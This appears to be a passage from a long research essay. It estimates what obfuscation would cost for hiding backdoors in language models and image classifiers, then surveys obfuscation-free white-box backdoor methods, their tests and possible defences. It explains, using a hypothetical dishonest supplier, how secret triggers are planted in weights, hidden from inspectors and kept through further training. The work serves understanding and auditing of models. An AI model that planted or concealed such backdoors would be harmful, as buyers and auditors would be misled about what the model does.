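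The assumptions are also newer than those of Jain, Lin and Sahai. One of them, evasive LWE, is roughly the assumption that certain hints about a lattice problem do not help an attacker if the values computable from them already look random. Cryptographers published attacks on some forms of it in 2025, and Suegami proposed two changes to the scheme that would avoid them. The team introduced another assumption, all-product LWE, and Suegami and colleagues explain why an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2019 does not work against it. Diamond iO also uses GGH15 to handle the input bits, so the history of the older maps is still relevant to the new code.

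### The 64-bit target

A function with 64 input bits and one output bit has a truth table of about 2.3 million terabytes, so an obfuscator that handled inputs of that length would do something a table can't. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of the Ethereum Foundation programme that houses the team, set a goal of obfuscating and evaluating a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. The team was then to present a paper at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference.

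Another version of PSE's roadmap shows more of the work as done and sets a less demanding target. The team can present either an obfuscator for an input of about 64 bits or a "concrete estimation" of the hardware and time such an obfuscator would need. According to this version, the team had implemented a circuit for multiplying encrypted values but had only a high-level design for noise refreshing, which longer inputs require.

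Noise was already the main obstacle in 2014. Apon and colleagues wanted a way to reduce it partway through a computation, as fully homomorphic encryption does, but the known methods needed information that a multilinear map has to keep secret. In the 2025 version of Diamond iO, the parameters still grow with the total length of the input, and noise refreshing is meant to stop that growth. The team plans to test noise refreshing first with a dummy in place of one of its hardest components, a pseudorandom function that the program must evaluate without revealing the key or the output.

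No report of a 64-bit run seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and Devcon does not meet until November. In August, PSE's blog listed only two posts about obfuscation, the May 2025 announcement and a May 2026 series on decryption keys for homomorphic encryption. Suegami and colleagues still wrote that iO "remains far from practical" at the start of their June 2026 revision of the Diamond iO paper, and the efficiency figures in the paper's abstract are estimates.

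Even a successful 64-bit run would leave the team a long way from obfuscating arbitrary programs. Its plan is to obfuscate only a small program that checks a proof and decrypts a result. The user would do the main computation under homomorphic encryption, generate a short proof that it was done correctly, and give the encrypted result and the proof to the obfuscated program. According to Sora and Enrico, suitable lattice-based proofs are longer than 10 KB, so the program would have to read more than 80,000 bits, over a thousand times the 64-bit target. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) write that the plan still needs practical ways to prove homomorphic computations correct, and to evaluate the pseudorandom function and check the proof inside the obfuscated program.

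### From a point function to a neuron

These runs measure constants that the theorems leave open, and they show which parts of an obfuscator use the most resources. They are much less useful for predicting the resources a large program would need. The obfuscated point function of Apon and colleagues grew 18-fold when its input went from 8 to 16 bits. If their formulas held for a loan record of 3,000 bits, a point function on it would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes, or four billion terabytes, at λ = 52. This estimate is for comparing a record with one secret value using the methods of 2014, and a different scheme could change it by many orders of magnitude.

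The number of input bits rose from 16 to 80, then fell to 4 because the newest code started again on different foundations, so the runs don't form a trend. None of them measured the step from simple programs to general circuits. Apon and colleagues left it out because, for a circuit of moderate size, it would have been less efficient than rewriting the circuit as a formula.

No one seems to have published a run of general-purpose iO on a neural network, but the read-once obfuscator could probably have handled a single neuron. For example, a neuron might have 20 yes-or-no inputs and whole-number weights between −4 and 4, and output yes if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. A branching program can read the inputs one by one and use its state to store the running sum, which takes at most 81 values. Halevi and colleagues found that two-valued symbols need an eighth of the disk space and time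 of sixteen-valued ones, so the obfuscated neuron would take roughly 1.1 TB and three days to produce, while its truth table would take 131 KB.

A layer of neurons is much harder, because a read-once program sees each input only once and has to track all the sums at once. Three such neurons would need up to 81³, or 531,441, states. Halevi and colleagues had reached about a hundred states and did not expect any implementation of the schemes available in 2017 to go much further.

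## What the construction would cost for a whole network

The read-once obfuscators could not handle even three neurons, but the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues requires the supplier to obfuscate every layer of a network at once. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what that would take. The whole-network figures below are calculations from stated assumptions, and other reasonable assumptions could change many of them several-fold.

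One example is a language model with a billion 8-bit weights, which fit in one gigabyte. It takes up to 1,000 tokens as input and returns the next one.

### From weights to gates

Nearly all of a network's computation consists of multiply-and-add steps, which multiply an incoming number by a weight and add the product to a running total. The weights are fixed, so the supplier can build them into the circuit. Multiplying by a fixed weight then means adding shifted copies of the incoming number, one for each 1 in the weight's binary form. The weight 83, for example, is 1010011 in binary, so the circuit adds the incoming number to copies of it shifted by one, four and six places.

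An 8-bit weight has four 1s on average, so multiplying by it takes three additions of about eight bits each, or 24 one-bit additions. Adding the product to a 24-bit running total takes another 24. Each one-bit addition with a carry takes nine AND, OR and NOT gates, so one multiply-and-add takes about 430 gates, or roughly 400.

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, uses each weight about once for every token it reads. A transformer with 20 layers and 2,048 numbers per token has about a billion weights, so reading 1,000 tokens takes about 10<sup>12</sup> multiply-and-adds, and the circuit needs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> gates. The attention steps, which compare each token with the earlier ones, need more gates per multiplication because both numbers vary with the input, but they add less than a tenth to the total.

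A longer window makes the circuit larger because a circuit cannot loop. An ordinary program stores each weight once and applies it at every position, while the circuit contains a thousand copies of the network, one for each token. These copies are nearly identical before obfuscation, so a file could store them once, but obfuscating the whole circuit would make them look unrelated, and the file would have to hold them all.

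### From gates back to neurons

The theorem delivers a neural network, so the supplier must turn the gates back into neurons. On bits, one ReLU neuron is enough for each gate:

$$a\ \text{AND}\ b=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad a\ \text{OR}\ b=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b).$$

A NOT gate needs no neuron, because the next neuron can include the negation by flipping the sign of one weight and changing its constant. Each neuron has two incoming weights and one constant, so the rebuilt network contains about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> numbers, 1.2 million times as many as the original. The factor of 1.2 million is the product of 1,000 for the tokens, 400 for the gates in a multiply-and-add, and 3 for the numbers in a neuron.

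The file would grow even more, to about 5 petabytes, or 5 million times the original gigabyte. Nearly all possible connections between neurons are absent, so the file has to list the ones that exist. With 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> neurons, each address takes 49 bits, and each neuron needs two addresses. Running the network would take only about 800 times as much arithmetic as before, because the original model also has to process all 1,000 tokens.

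All of this growth happens before any obfuscation. The obfuscators described so far work on circuits or equally simple programs, so a supplier using them cannot avoid the growth by leaving the network unconverted.

### A small image classifier

Comparison with a much smaller network shows which of these factors depend on size. Suppose a classifier takes a 28 by 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit, passes the 784 pixel values to 32 hidden neurons, and has ten outputs. It has 25,408 weights and uses each once per image, so its circuit has about ten million gates.

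| | Language model | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10<sup>9</sup> | 25,408 |
| Multiply-and-adds per answer | 10<sup>12</sup> | 25,408 |
| Gates | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Numbers in the rebuilt network | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Size blowup with no obfuscation | 1.2 million | 1,200 |

The classifier version of the theorem also places 2n + 1 copies of the circuit in the final network. For 784 pixels that is 1,569 copies, which raises the blowup from 1,200 to about 1.9 million. The copies guard against borderline numbers, which never occur in an image stored with 8 bits per pixel. A practical supplier could therefore use one copy and keep the blowup at 1,200, but the guarantee would then cover only images stored this way.

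The backdoor's own check is a bigger problem for a network this small. The trigger fits in the image, since the lowest bits of the 784 pixels can hold a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. But checking a standard short elliptic-curve signature takes a few thousand multiplications of 256-bit numbers, each needing roughly a million gates. The check would therefore need about three billion gates, 300 times the size of the classifier, and the honest supplier would have to add the same number of idle gates. The rebuilt network would be about 350,000 times the size of the original.

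Leaving out the signature would remove nearly all of the padding for a small model, since the pseudorandom generator that remains needs perhaps 100,000 gates, or 1% of the classifier. Customers could then copy the trigger from one another, though. For the language model, a signature check of three billion gates would be negligible, but the theorem for language models doesn't include a signature.

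### The bound of twice |C|

The best theoretical bounds give an obfuscated program of size 2|C| plus a polynomial in λ, the depth and the input length. For the language model, 2|C| is 8 × 10<sup>14</sup>. If the obfuscated program were an ordinary circuit of that size, the rebuilt network would hold 2.4 million times as many numbers as the original. This estimate is far too low, because the bound measures only the program's length, and the network has to contain the whole computation of running it.

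The unknown remainder may be larger than the first term. With λ = 128 and a full prompt of about n = 17,000 bits, a remainder of λ³n² would be 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about the size of the model's circuit. But if an attacker's advantage is 2<sup>−√λ</sup>, the security proof requires λ to be above 289 million for a prompt of that length. Even a remainder of only λ² would then be about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup>, a hundred times the first term.

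The image classifier's input has 6,272 bits, so under the same assumption λ is 39 million, which alone is nearly twice the first term of 20 million. A leading factor of two is therefore a poor guide to the obfuscated size of a small network, because the remainder accounts for almost all of it.

### Runtimes that outlast the universe

Published estimates of the whole computation are rough. The best known are in three essays that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published between June and August 2026. In *Obfuscation*, Buterin (2026) describes the running time of provably secure iO as "literally galactic" and puts it somewhere above λ<sup>10</sup>, with λ normally 100 or 120. He attributes this to nested encryption. The evaluator runs one encryption scheme inside another and repeats the work for each bit of an intermediate value of several megabytes. All of this sits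 inside a further layer, which the evaluator runs once for each bit of the input.

In his second essay, on Diamond iO, he adds that the running time of one of these older protocols works out to longer than the lifetime of the universe. With λ = 100, however, λ<sup>10</sup> is 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which a processor doing 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second finishes in under 12 days. In the universe's 13.8 billion years, that processor would do more than 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations, which is close to λ<sup>16</sup>. So either "over λ<sup>10</sup>" means far more than λ<sup>10</sup>, or it is a factor that multiplies the size of the program.

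If it multiplies the number of gates, the image classifier would need 10<sup>27</sup> operations for one digit, which would take the same processor about 300,000 years. The language model would need 4 × 10<sup>34</sup> operations for one token, which would take about 900 times the age of the universe. These figures are not forecasts, but the gap between them shows how much the size of the network matters when each gate requires so many operations.

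Buterin sees two ways obfuscation could become practical. In the first, obfuscation is now where SNARKs, which are very short proofs that a computation was done correctly, were in 2010. Researchers, helped by AI systems, then remove one bottleneck after another until obfuscation "only" takes a day on a powerful graphics processor. He thinks that would be enough for many interesting applications. In the second, cryptographers get better at inventing new assumptions and judging which are safe.

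Suppose obfuscation reached the target of running a million-gate program in a day, which is about 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a processor doing 10<sup>14</sup> a second. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of gates, the image classifier would take ten days per digit and the language model about a million years per token.

### How Diamond iO handles the input

Diamond iO, the scheme by Suegami and colleagues behind the Ethereum Foundation's prototype, uses matrix products in the outermost of these layers instead of one encryption per input bit.

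Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, explains the scheme as a modification of attribute-based encryption, a kind of encryption in which a ciphertext opens only if a public computation gives the right result. Every wire of the circuit has a public matrix B. An encoding of the bit m on that wire is

$$c=s\,(B-mG)+e,$$

where s is secret, G is a fixed public matrix, and e is a small random error. Anyone who holds encodings of two bits can compute an encoding of their sum by adding. For a product of bits a and b, the evaluator computes

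$$c_{ab}=b\,c_a+c_b\,G^{-1}(B_a).$$

Here G<sup>−1</sup>(B<sub>a</sub>) is a matrix of zeros and ones that gives B<sub>a</sub> when multiplied by G. The terms with s then combine into an encoding of ab under a new matrix, B<sub>b</sub>G<sup>−1</sup>(B<sub>a</sub>). The formula contains b, so the evaluator has to know one of the two bits. This is a serious limit, because the evaluator must not know the weights of a hidden model.

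The scheme gets around this by first encrypting the hidden part with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). The evaluator receives the encrypted weights and an encoding of each of their bits. The ciphertext bits are public, so the evaluator can multiply their encodings freely. It runs the model under FHE and carries out the same computation on the encodings, which gives it an encrypted answer and an encoding of each bit of that answer.

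The evaluator receives the FHE decryption key only in encoded form. Decryption mostly multiplies the key by ciphertext bits, and the evaluator knows those bits, so the product formula works even though the key is hidden. The final matrix depends on every gate the evaluator computed, and the data needed to recover the answer works with only one final matrix. A user who runs a different circuit to decrypt the weights therefore gets nothing useful.

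The evaluator still needs encodings of its own input. The supplier can't hand over encodings of both 0 and 1 for each input bit, because subtracting one from the other would leave sG plus a small error, from which anyone could recover s. In Diamond iO, the supplier instead publishes matrices for each input position, and the evaluator multiplies together the ones that match its bits. The technique comes from GGH15, the multilinear map behind the 9-terabyte read-once program. Buterin says the older use of GGH15 to evaluate the whole program turned out to be insecure, and that Diamond iO uses it only to encode the input.

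### What a 2<sup>118</sup>-fold speed-up leaves

In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Suegami and colleagues estimate that the matrix products make this step at least 2<sup>118</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup>) times faster. The step now takes less than 10<sup>−31</sup> percent of the total evaluation time. They also compare the step with FE decryption for programs that compute pseudorandom functions on inputs of length L. The old step took at least on the order of L<sup>5</sup> times as long as FE decryption, and the new one takes on the order of 1/L<sup>2</sup> times as long. For a prompt of 17,000 bits, ignoring constants, the old ratio would be about 10<sup>21</sup>, so the improvement matters most for the long inputs that language models read.

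The whole evaluation speeds up by much less than 2<sup>118</sup>. If both estimates are near their stated limits, the old step took about 330 times as long as everything that remains, so removing it makes the evaluation a few hundred times faster. The true speedup could be larger or smaller because both figures are limits.

The percentage also sets a minimum for the remaining time. If a step takes less than one part in 10<sup>33</sup> of an evaluation and consists of at least one operation, the evaluation takes more than 10<sup>33</sup> operations. A processor doing 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would need over 20 times the age of the universe. Products of large matrices take at least millions of operations, so the real total in that comparison must be millions of times higher. Buterin describes Diamond iO's running time as merely "planetary", and says it is still infeasible today but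 perhaps a few optimisations away from use. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum of 10<sup>33</sup> operations unless he has smaller programs or other parameters in mind.

FE decryption dominates the running time because it expands every gate of the program in two stages. Each gate becomes an FHE operation on long ciphertexts, and each bit of that operation becomes a product of encodings, computed by multiplying large vectors by large matrices. The matrix products for the input process only the input bits.

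Benchmarks from 2017, quoted by Sora and Enrico, give an idea of how long the inner layer takes to run. One run evaluated a tree of 127 NAND gates (each an AND followed by a NOT) on 128 encoded bits in 643 milliseconds, or about 5 milliseconds per gate. Another evaluated a tree of 1,023 gates on 1,024 encoded bits in 9,411 milliseconds, or about 9 milliseconds per gate. The time per gate nearly doubled even though the second tree is only three levels deeper, partly because every multiplication enlarges the errors, so a deeper circuit needs longer numbers throughout.

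Suppose one FHE operation takes a million gates, which is a low estimate. At 5 milliseconds per gate, computing one gate of the original model would take about 80 minutes. One token from the language model would take about 60 billion years, and one digit from the image classifier about 1,600 years. Thousands of graphics processors and better code could shorten these times. But the 5-millisecond figure comes from a tree seven levels deep, while the language model's circuit is more than 10,000 levels deep. If each level added ten bits to the error, every number in the encodings would need 100,000 bits.

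The input is a long way from a prompt as well, since PSE's 2026 target of 64 input bits holds fewer than four tokens.

### Costs that could fall

The first factor that could be reduced is the precision of the model. If the weights and the signals between neurons had only one bit each, multiplying would take almost no gates, and adding up the results would take about nine gates per weight instead of 400. The language model would then need about 10<sup>13</sup> gates. One-bit models are usually less accurate for their size, so the supplier might need more weights.

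The 400 gates also reflect the decision to work on single bits. The encodings in Diamond iO can hold larger numbers, which makes a multiply-and-add close to a single operation. The other parts of a network, such as ReLU, are harder because they compare numbers. Sora and Enrico's milestones include a way to use encoded data to look up values in public tables, which could replace many gates at once. However, this saving disappears if the supplier has to deliver a neural network. A network that works on encodings must do exact arithmetic on numbers with hundreds or thousands of bits, and its neurons have to build that arithmetic from gates again.

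A larger saving comes from obfuscating less. The Machina iO team plans to run the main computation under FHE and obfuscate only the program that checks and decrypts the result. Suegami and Bottazzi propose using a single such program, which they call root iO, for every application. Obfuscation would then take the same amount of work for a tiny classifier as for a large language model. Many parties could produce the program together, and it would be secure as long as one of them was honest.

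This arrangement might suit a dishonest supplier, who would ship the weights encrypted. A buyer could not tell encrypted clean weights from encrypted backdoored ones of the same length. Padding would also be less of a problem, because hiding the exact size of encrypted data takes only some extra random-looking bits.

The FHE computation would remain. If each gate took one millisecond, the language model would take about 13,000 years per token on one machine, and the classifier would take under three hours per digit. A supplier could shorten both times by running many machines in parallel and using FHE schemes designed for arithmetic on whole numbers. But if the result had to be a neural network, and each FHE gate required a million neurons, the language model would grow to about 10<sup>21</sup> numbers, a trillion times its original size. The neurons that generate the proof would add to that.

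This limit applies to any scheme that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs. The user has to do some encrypted computation for every step that depends on the weights, and the input can affect every weight's contribution to the answer. Better schemes can reduce the computation per step, but they can't skip steps without changing the model.

### Obfuscation by shuffling gates

One family of obfuscators avoids encrypted computation. In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose making repeated random changes to a circuit, each time replacing a small group of gates with a different group that computes the same thing. The output is an ordinary circuit that works on unencrypted bits. Converting it to a network would take one or two neurons per gate, so the network's size would depend only on how many gates the mixing adds.

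Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, explains why the method starts by making the circuit reversible, meaning it can run backwards as well as forwards. An AND gate destroys information, since three of its four possible inputs give the same output. A long random chain of such gates tends to end up with only a few possible outputs, so mixing them hides little. A large random reversible circuit plausibly behaves like a secure cipher, and anyone can replace a reversible gate with as many others as they like that have the same combined effect.

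The gate Buterin uses acts on three wires. It flips the third wire unless the first carries 0 and the second carries 1, and it leaves the first two unchanged. Two of these gates can replace one ordinary gate. His example, an adder for two 2-bit numbers, has eight ordinary gates and becomes a circuit of 16 reversible gates on 14 wires, eight of which start at zero to hold intermediate results.

Those extra wires could let an attacker learn something about the circuit's interior, either by starting them at values they should never have or by running the circuit backwards from a made-up output. A hardening step prevents this by adding more wires and writing the answer onto fresh output wires, whatever those wires held before. Next comes gadgetization, which Buterin says makes up for the present limits of mixing, and then the mixing itself.

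Making the language model's computation reversible would alone take 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> gates. At two neurons per reversible gate, the network would hold about 5 million times as many numbers as the original, before hardening or mixing. The image classifier would be about 5,000 times its original size. If mixing then multiplied the number of gates by a thousand, which is purely a guess, the classifier would grow to about 120 billion numbers. Existing hardware could handle that size, which is far smaller than any of the encryption-based estimates for the classifier.

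Local mixing lacks a security proof that rests on well-studied problems. Canetti and colleagues show that they could obfuscate every circuit if they had an obfuscator for random circuits of limited length, which they consider a relatively weak requirement. It is not known whether local mixing meets even that requirement. Buterin compares the field to the design of hash functions, where cryptographers spent decades proposing functions, breaking them and learning from the breaks. He calls local mixing "a wild and risky bet" and points to the many failed attempts at white-box cryptography, which tried to hide keys inside published code. He writes that the inventors of local mixing hope to use AI to compress those decades of attack and repair into a few years, and to accept higher overhead in return.

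For Snoogle, broken obfuscation would be worse than a slow program. Anyone who undid the mixing could read the backdoor's check in every model already sold, and Snoogle could not recall those copies.

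## White-box backdoors that need no obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues left open whether a tool weaker than iO could hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights. Since 2022, researchers have described at least five methods that do not use obfuscation, and none of them makes the model larger. These methods hide the backdoor in numbers that honest training draws at random, or that look random after training. Their triggers can do much less than those of obfuscation-based backdoors, and only some of the methods come with a proof.

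### A secret in the random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues published two of these methods in 2022, alongside the signature backdoor that only defeats testers limited to queries. One of them applies to random Fourier features, a cheap way to train a classifier. The network multiplies the input x by a random matrix, adds random offsets b, and takes cosines:

$$\phi_j(x)=\cos\!\big(2\pi(\langle g_j,x\rangle+b_j)\big),\qquad h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x)\Big).$$

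Each row g<sub>j</sub> of the matrix consists of independent Gaussian random numbers, which training never changes. Training sets only the weights w<sub>j</sub>.

To plant the backdoor, Snoogle chooses a secret vector s and draws the rows so that ⟨g<sub>j</sub>, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to a record then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. For example, a feature that was cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 7.6) = −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and a refused loan becomes an approved one. The network contains no check that an inspector could find, because it runs the same formula on every input.

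Someone who knew the direction of s would see that the rows lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Without it, telling these rows from ordinary Gaussian ones is the continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers already rely on.

However, the backdoor is of little use to Snoogle. It is replicable, because the same s works on every record. Worse, an efficient attacker without the key can find alterations that work better than the ones the backdoor provides, as Bogdanov and colleagues report, crediting the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

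The other 2022 method applies to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons whose weights are random. The network adds up the neurons' outputs and outputs yes if the total exceeds a tuned threshold. Snoogle draws the weights with extra variance θ along a secret direction ν, a unit vector with few non-zero entries. If Snoogle adds the trigger λν to an input that has almost no component along ν, the extra variance adds θλ² to the variance of the number entering each neuron. The average output of a ReLU neuron is proportional to the standard deviation of that number, so the trigger raises the total and can only change the answer from no to yes.

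Detecting the extra variance is known as sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Cryptographers believe it is hard because an efficient method would also find cliques (groups of mutually connected points) hidden in large random graphs. The guarantee is weaker than for Fourier features because the best efficient test's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

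Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) published code for the Fourier-feature backdoor in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. As far as they could tell, no one had done so in the four years since the backdoor was proposed. Their code uses only the Python libraries numpy and scipy and draws the matrix by either an approximate or an exact procedure. They checked the formula behind the exact one to within about 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. Statistical tests on the weights and on the model's answers detected no difference between backdoored and clean models, whether the secret involved a small or a large share of the inputs.

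Those tests are much weaker evidence than the proof, because an attack on the hidden direction would not look like a standard statistical test. The reduction from lattice problems rules out cleverer tests, but Collins and colleagues did not reproduce it. Their results mostly show that planting this backdoor takes ordinary numerical code and no cryptographic software.

### Deep networks with a frozen random layer

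The networks in both 2022 results have one hidden layer and learn very little. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues posted a construction for deep networks, also published at the machine-learning conference ICML. The construction's only assumption is that Learning With Errors is hard.

The first layer of the network must multiply the input by an m-by-n matrix A of Gaussian random numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training must leave A unchanged. Engineers use such layers because a random matrix shrinks data while roughly preserving the distances between points. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values. The remaining layers can be trained freely, as long as together they are bi-Lipschitz, which means that the distance between two outputs is always within a constant factor of the distance between their inputs. ReLU breaks this rule because it turns every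 negative number into zero. The network can instead use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01.

Snoogle picks a random vector z whose n entries are each +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, and the network gives nearly the same output. The two inputs collide, even though they differ in every coordinate.

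Honest networks have such vectors too, but nobody knows how to find one efficiently. A random sign vector has a probability of roughly 2<sup>−n</sup> of making all m entries of Az about 2<sup>n/m</sup> times smaller than usual, and there are 2<sup>n</sup> sign vectors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, z makes Az about 10<sup>30</sup> times smaller, while the best efficient algorithms known for an ordinary random matrix make it only about ten times smaller. The backdoor therefore gives Snoogle knowledge of such a vector without changing the kind of network.

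Bogdanov and colleagues measure the backdoor's strength by comparing two gaps between outputs. One is the smallest gap that an efficient outsider can produce between any two different inputs. The other is the largest gap between any x and x + z. The strength is the first divided by the second, and for a network of depth d it is at least of order

$$\frac{\alpha^{d}\cdot 2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{n}\;m^{1/2+\varepsilon}\;\gamma^{\,d-1}}.$$

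α is the constant in the leaky ReLU, γ limits how unevenly each later weight matrix stretches its input, and ε can be any positive number. With n = 10,000, m = 100, five layers, α = 0.01 and γ = 2, the strength is about 10<sup>16</sup>, ignoring constants and the factor m<sup>ε</sup>. Any strength above 1 gives Snoogle an advantage that no efficient outsider has.

### How well the frozen layer hides its secret

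The undetectability guarantee is statistical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This distance is the largest advantage any test can have in telling the two distributions apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor changes only how the first layer is drawn, and the rest of the training procedure is the same.

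The proof has to account for a bias in Snoogle's procedure, which is more likely than honest sampling to produce a matrix with many vectors like z, in proportion to how many it has. If some matrices had far more of these vectors than others, a test could look for those matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues show that when m is much smaller than n, nearly all random matrices have almost the same number, so the bias is slight.

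The difference between backdoored and honest weights is not negligible, though, and the paper gives an efficient test that detects it. Forcing Az to be near zero removes one of the n directions in which each row can vary. The sum of the squared weights then averages about mn − m, compared with mn for an honest matrix. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the honest sum averages one million, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and the backdoored sum averages 100 less. The test's advantage is about 3%, which is too small to show that any single model is backdoored. But an auditor who collected 800 models from Snoogle, each with its own backdoored first layer, would find their average sum about two standard deviations too low. Collecting models would not help in the same way against the iO construction, where the advantage is negligible.

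Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network has a frozen layer of 256 by 784 numbers and produces an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar pictures should lie close together. They chose an embedding because the layers after the first must not shrink the data, and a classifier with ten outputs would have to shrink it. A simple linear classifier gets about 89% of the test pictures right when it uses the embedding, against at most 84% when it uses the pixels. The backdoor changed a picture of an ankle boot into a visibly different picture, but the network placed these two much closer together than it placed the original and another picture of a boot.

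The test shows that a network obeying the three constraints can learn something, but it has little to do with the theorem's guarantee. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2<sup>n/m</sup> is only about 8, and √(m/n) is 0.57. Adding up the squared weights would identify the backdoored layer about 58% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the distance for this size. They note that collisions can be made far closer than the theorem allows, though this loses the statistical guarantee. They suggest that no efficient test would detect the backdoor even then, but this remains a conjecture.

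They also tested whether an outsider could match the backdoor, using single random layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted vector gave outputs of size 1.6 to 3.3 ten-billionths. The smallest output found by three other algorithms was more than a hundred million times larger. These runs, too, used much closer collisions than the statistical guarantee covers.

### What a collision is good for

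Snoogle could not run its original business with this backdoor. An applicant who adds z to a refused record gets refused again, because adding z doesn't change the network's output. Snoogle can't choose that output, let alone make the network follow a hidden policy when a trigger is present. A collision is useful against a system that compares outputs. For example, a filter that blocks pictures resembling a known one could be made to block a picture that looks quite different. Adding z several times also works, so the difference between the two pictures can be large, but it always follows the same pattern. Anyone who has both pictures can find that pattern by subtracting one from the other.

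Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use the same trick to prove ownership of a network later. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for a string of zeros. This works as proof because nobody else can efficiently produce such a vector.

A buyer worried about the dishonest use has a simple defence, which also works against the Fourier-feature backdoor. Both backdoors depend on the supplier drawing the random matrix. If the buyer draws it instead, or insists that the supplier compute it from a public random string, nobody knows a z for it. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because an honest matrix is random anyway. The defence doesn't work for a model in which training has set every weight.

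### Trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 deal with models of that kind. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary and colleagues start from an ordinary trained image classifier and change only its final, fully connected layers. They add a faint signal along a secret sparse direction, as in the 2022 ReLU network, and cover it with Gaussian noise. The trigger is a fixed, faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 steps out of 255 and makes the classifier assign images to one class the attacker picked in advance.

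They tested three kinds of network on photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. The "noise only" column gives results for the same classifier with the noise but without the secret signal.

| Images | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Triggered images sent to target class |
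|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
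| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The theorem in this paper compares the backdoored model with the noise-only one. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell them apart with an advantage that stays above zero as the layers get wider. The theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width, and the table suggests that these networks are too small for it to apply. A thousand labelled images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. That would probably distinguish most of the backdoored ConvNet and ResNet-18 models from their noise-only versions, which lost at most 0.2 points. Only the backdoored Vision Transformers come close to being indistinguishable by this test.

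Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must pass the noise-only model, since the noise is too weak to change many of its answers. In their measurements, the model agreed with the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of images. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that weights with added noise are no longer the product of ordinary training. Honest suppliers could add a little noise much more easily than they could obfuscate their models, but if none of them does, a buyer who finds the noise could still reject the model.

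Three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, did poorly. All three try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. Choudhary and colleagues scored each detector by the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models and the share of noise-only models it flagged. The scores averaged 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, respectively. With only ten models of each kind per configuration, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would score about 0.16, so Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. FeatureRE mostly flagged every model or none. UNICORN did better in some configurations. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, for example, it flagged nine of the ten backdoored models and four of the ten noise-only models.

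Further training on a small clean data set sometimes removed the backdoor. After 20 rounds, the trigger still worked on over 99% of CIFAR-10 images for the ConvNet and the Vision Transformer, but on only 3.1% of house numbers for ResNet-18. A single round restored much of the lost accuracy. Snoogle could therefore run that round and then deliver a model with nearly normal accuracy and, in some cases, an intact backdoor.

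Eggen and colleagues object to planting a random direction. A classifier that can tell cats from dogs must already have an internal direction that separates them, so their attack finds that direction and strengthens it in the weights. They then optimise a trigger to move images from one chosen class to another. They add a layer during training and merge it into the output layer afterwards, so the delivered model has its usual size and shape.

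They tested a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on ordinary photographs and biomedical images, and report consistently high attack success with a negligible loss of accuracy. They also tried five defences: pruning followed by further training, clipping the weights, adding noise to the weights, and two methods that reconstruct triggers, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv. None neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

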